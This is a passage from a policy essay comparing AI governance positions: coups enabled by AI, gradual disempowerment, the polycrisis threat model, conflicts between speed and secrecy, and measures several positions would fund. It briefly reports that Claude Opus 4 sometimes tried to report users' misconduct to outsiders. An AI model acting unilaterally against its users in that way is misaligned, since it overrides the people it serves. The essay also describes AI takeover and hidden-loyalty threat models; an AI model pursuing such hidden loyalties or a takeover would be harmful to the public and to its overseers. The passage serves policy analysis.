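The other five positions mostly treat the government as the protector. People who worry about power focus on a government, or a company close to it, that no longer needs everyone else's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, and an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They also warn of AI systems with hidden loyalties to the person who had them built.

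People could lose influence gradually, without anyone planning a takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper of that name. Governments now need citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need them as staff, which gives ordinary people bargaining power beyond their votes. If AI did most of this work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies, much as some oil states fund themselves from oil and largely ignore their citizens. Each step might look sensible, since a company that refused to hand decisions to AI would lose business to one that did. People who tried to reverse the trend through politics would face institutions that no longer depended on them.

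In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes how AI could cause several kinds of harm that make one another much worse, until their combined effect is catastrophic. Like Kasirzadeh, he thinks AI could wear down a society's capacity to respond. Several crises at once could overload its institutions, unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong, and the rich could protect themselves and lose interest in a solution.

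He starts from a world in which AI improves rapidly and spreads widely, but no single actor dominates and people can still keep up with the changes. He does not need to assume a sudden leap in AI or a machine with an insatiable goal. As AI took over more decisions, it might pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of things people care about more. A misaligned AI could also take over such a society more easily, so his argument adds to the case about loss of control instead of competing with it.

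This position implies modest spending, much of which would go to bodies outside the executive. Congress could fund inspectors to examine how police, soldiers and intelligence agencies use AI. It could also require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and require several people to approve any change to the AI's instructions. Competition authorities could limit how much of the economy depends on one or two developers.

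The obvious objection is that almost any social problem could count as part of a polycrisis. Bales aims only to show that the danger is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately leaves aside the ways AI might strengthen institutions. A gradual process also gives voters time to object. Bales can answer that the process weakens the institutions voters would use, but nobody has shown that this is happening quickly or that it would be permanent. The warning about coups deserves more weight in a security budget than the broader theory because it concerns particular systems that inspectors can examine.

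### Where the positions conflict

Speed and caution conflict less than politicians often suggest. Egan and colleagues argue that a serious accident could set AI back for decades, as Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power in 1979. That accident killed nobody, yet more than 30 years passed before the government approved another new reactor. The comparison is imperfect, because orders for reactors had already collapsed over costs, but it gives people who want speed a reason to support safety measures. Speed and caution mainly conflict when a delay is long enough for a rival to catch up. If American developers held back new models for six months and the Chinese lag shrank by nearly as much, that would support the case for speed. If the lag barely changed, as the estimates about copied models suggest, caution would give up much less of the American lead than its critics claim. Anthropic's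 delay of about six weeks is too short to show which would happen.

People who agree on the danger can still disagree about secrecy. A country that wants to stay ahead hides how it speeds up its research, but general preparedness depends on companies telling the government and one another what went wrong. Deterrence also requires some openness, because a rival that can see nothing may assume the worst. At present, being open can hurt a company. Egan and colleagues report that Anthropic was criticized for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders, although other companies' models turned out to do the same. They also mention a developer that reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests involving weapons of mass destruction.

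The best evidence would be a record of what each disclosure led to. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found further intrusions, and this favours disclosure. If investigators traced an attack to details in a published report, that would favour secrecy, or at least limiting reports to governments and affected companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful models to be widely available so that defenders can use them, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most dangerous ones from spreading. Officials could test these positions on the next few open-weight models with strong cyber skills by counting how many serious flaws defenders found and repaired with each model in its first six months, and how many organisations attackers broke into with it. They should count small hospitals and water companies separately, because a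 good result for large software firms could hide a bad one for everybody else. The results would be a poor guide to biology, where a single successful attack could outweigh thousands of useful experiments.

A less familiar conflict is over whether to protect data centres. Deterrence by sabotage, as in MAIM, works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, but Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt. A government therefore can't pursue both strategies fully. It could test MAIM's premise by comparing its past intelligence estimates of secret Chinese models with what those models could do when they were released. Deterrence would look more practical if the estimates were usually accurate, but resilience would be the better investment if they were often wrong by six months or more.

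The hardest conflict is over the power of the state. Policy agility relies partly on emergency powers, and an American president who declares a national emergency can activate more than 130 dormant laws. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. People who fear concentrated power would want strict end dates and a vote in Congress before any extension. Their case would be stronger if a government used AI emergency powers for unrelated purposes or refused to let inspectors see its own systems, and weaker if the powers ended on time and courts could review how officials had used them.

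### What several positions would fund

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), RAND's Predd, Baker and colleagues hope to turn a polarised argument into work on concrete strategies. The rival positions already overlap a good deal on individual measures.

| Measure | Positions that give a reason to fund it | Where resistance is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of frontier models | Misuse, loss of control, preparedness, lead over rivals | People who fear state power, if only the executive sees the results |
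| Confidential reports of incidents and near misses | Loss of control, safe integration, preparedness | Companies worried about lawsuits and trade secrets |
| DNA screening, repair crews and manual backups | Misuse, loss of control, preparedness, and a lead that can survive shocks | Companies that would bear part of the cost |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Loss of control, preparedness, concentration of power | People who fear leaks to rivals |
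| Protection of model weights against theft | Misuse, loss of control, lead over rivals | Supporters of open models, if it becomes a reason to ban publication |
| Independent checks on government AI | Safe integration, loss of control, concentration of power | Officials who want faster adoption |

Agreement on a measure does not prove that it works, and some of the agreement would disappear once officials settled the details. Four of the positions support government testing, for instance, but Zelikow would keep the most sensitive work secret, the administration wants good relations with the companies, and people who fear concentrated power want somebody outside the executive to see the results. As a possible compromise on outside access, Egan and colleagues propose regular reports to Congress that could be partly classified, with public versions of whatever is safe to release. Congress would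 still need its own technical staff to interpret the tests, or it would have to rely on the agencies it was supposed to check.
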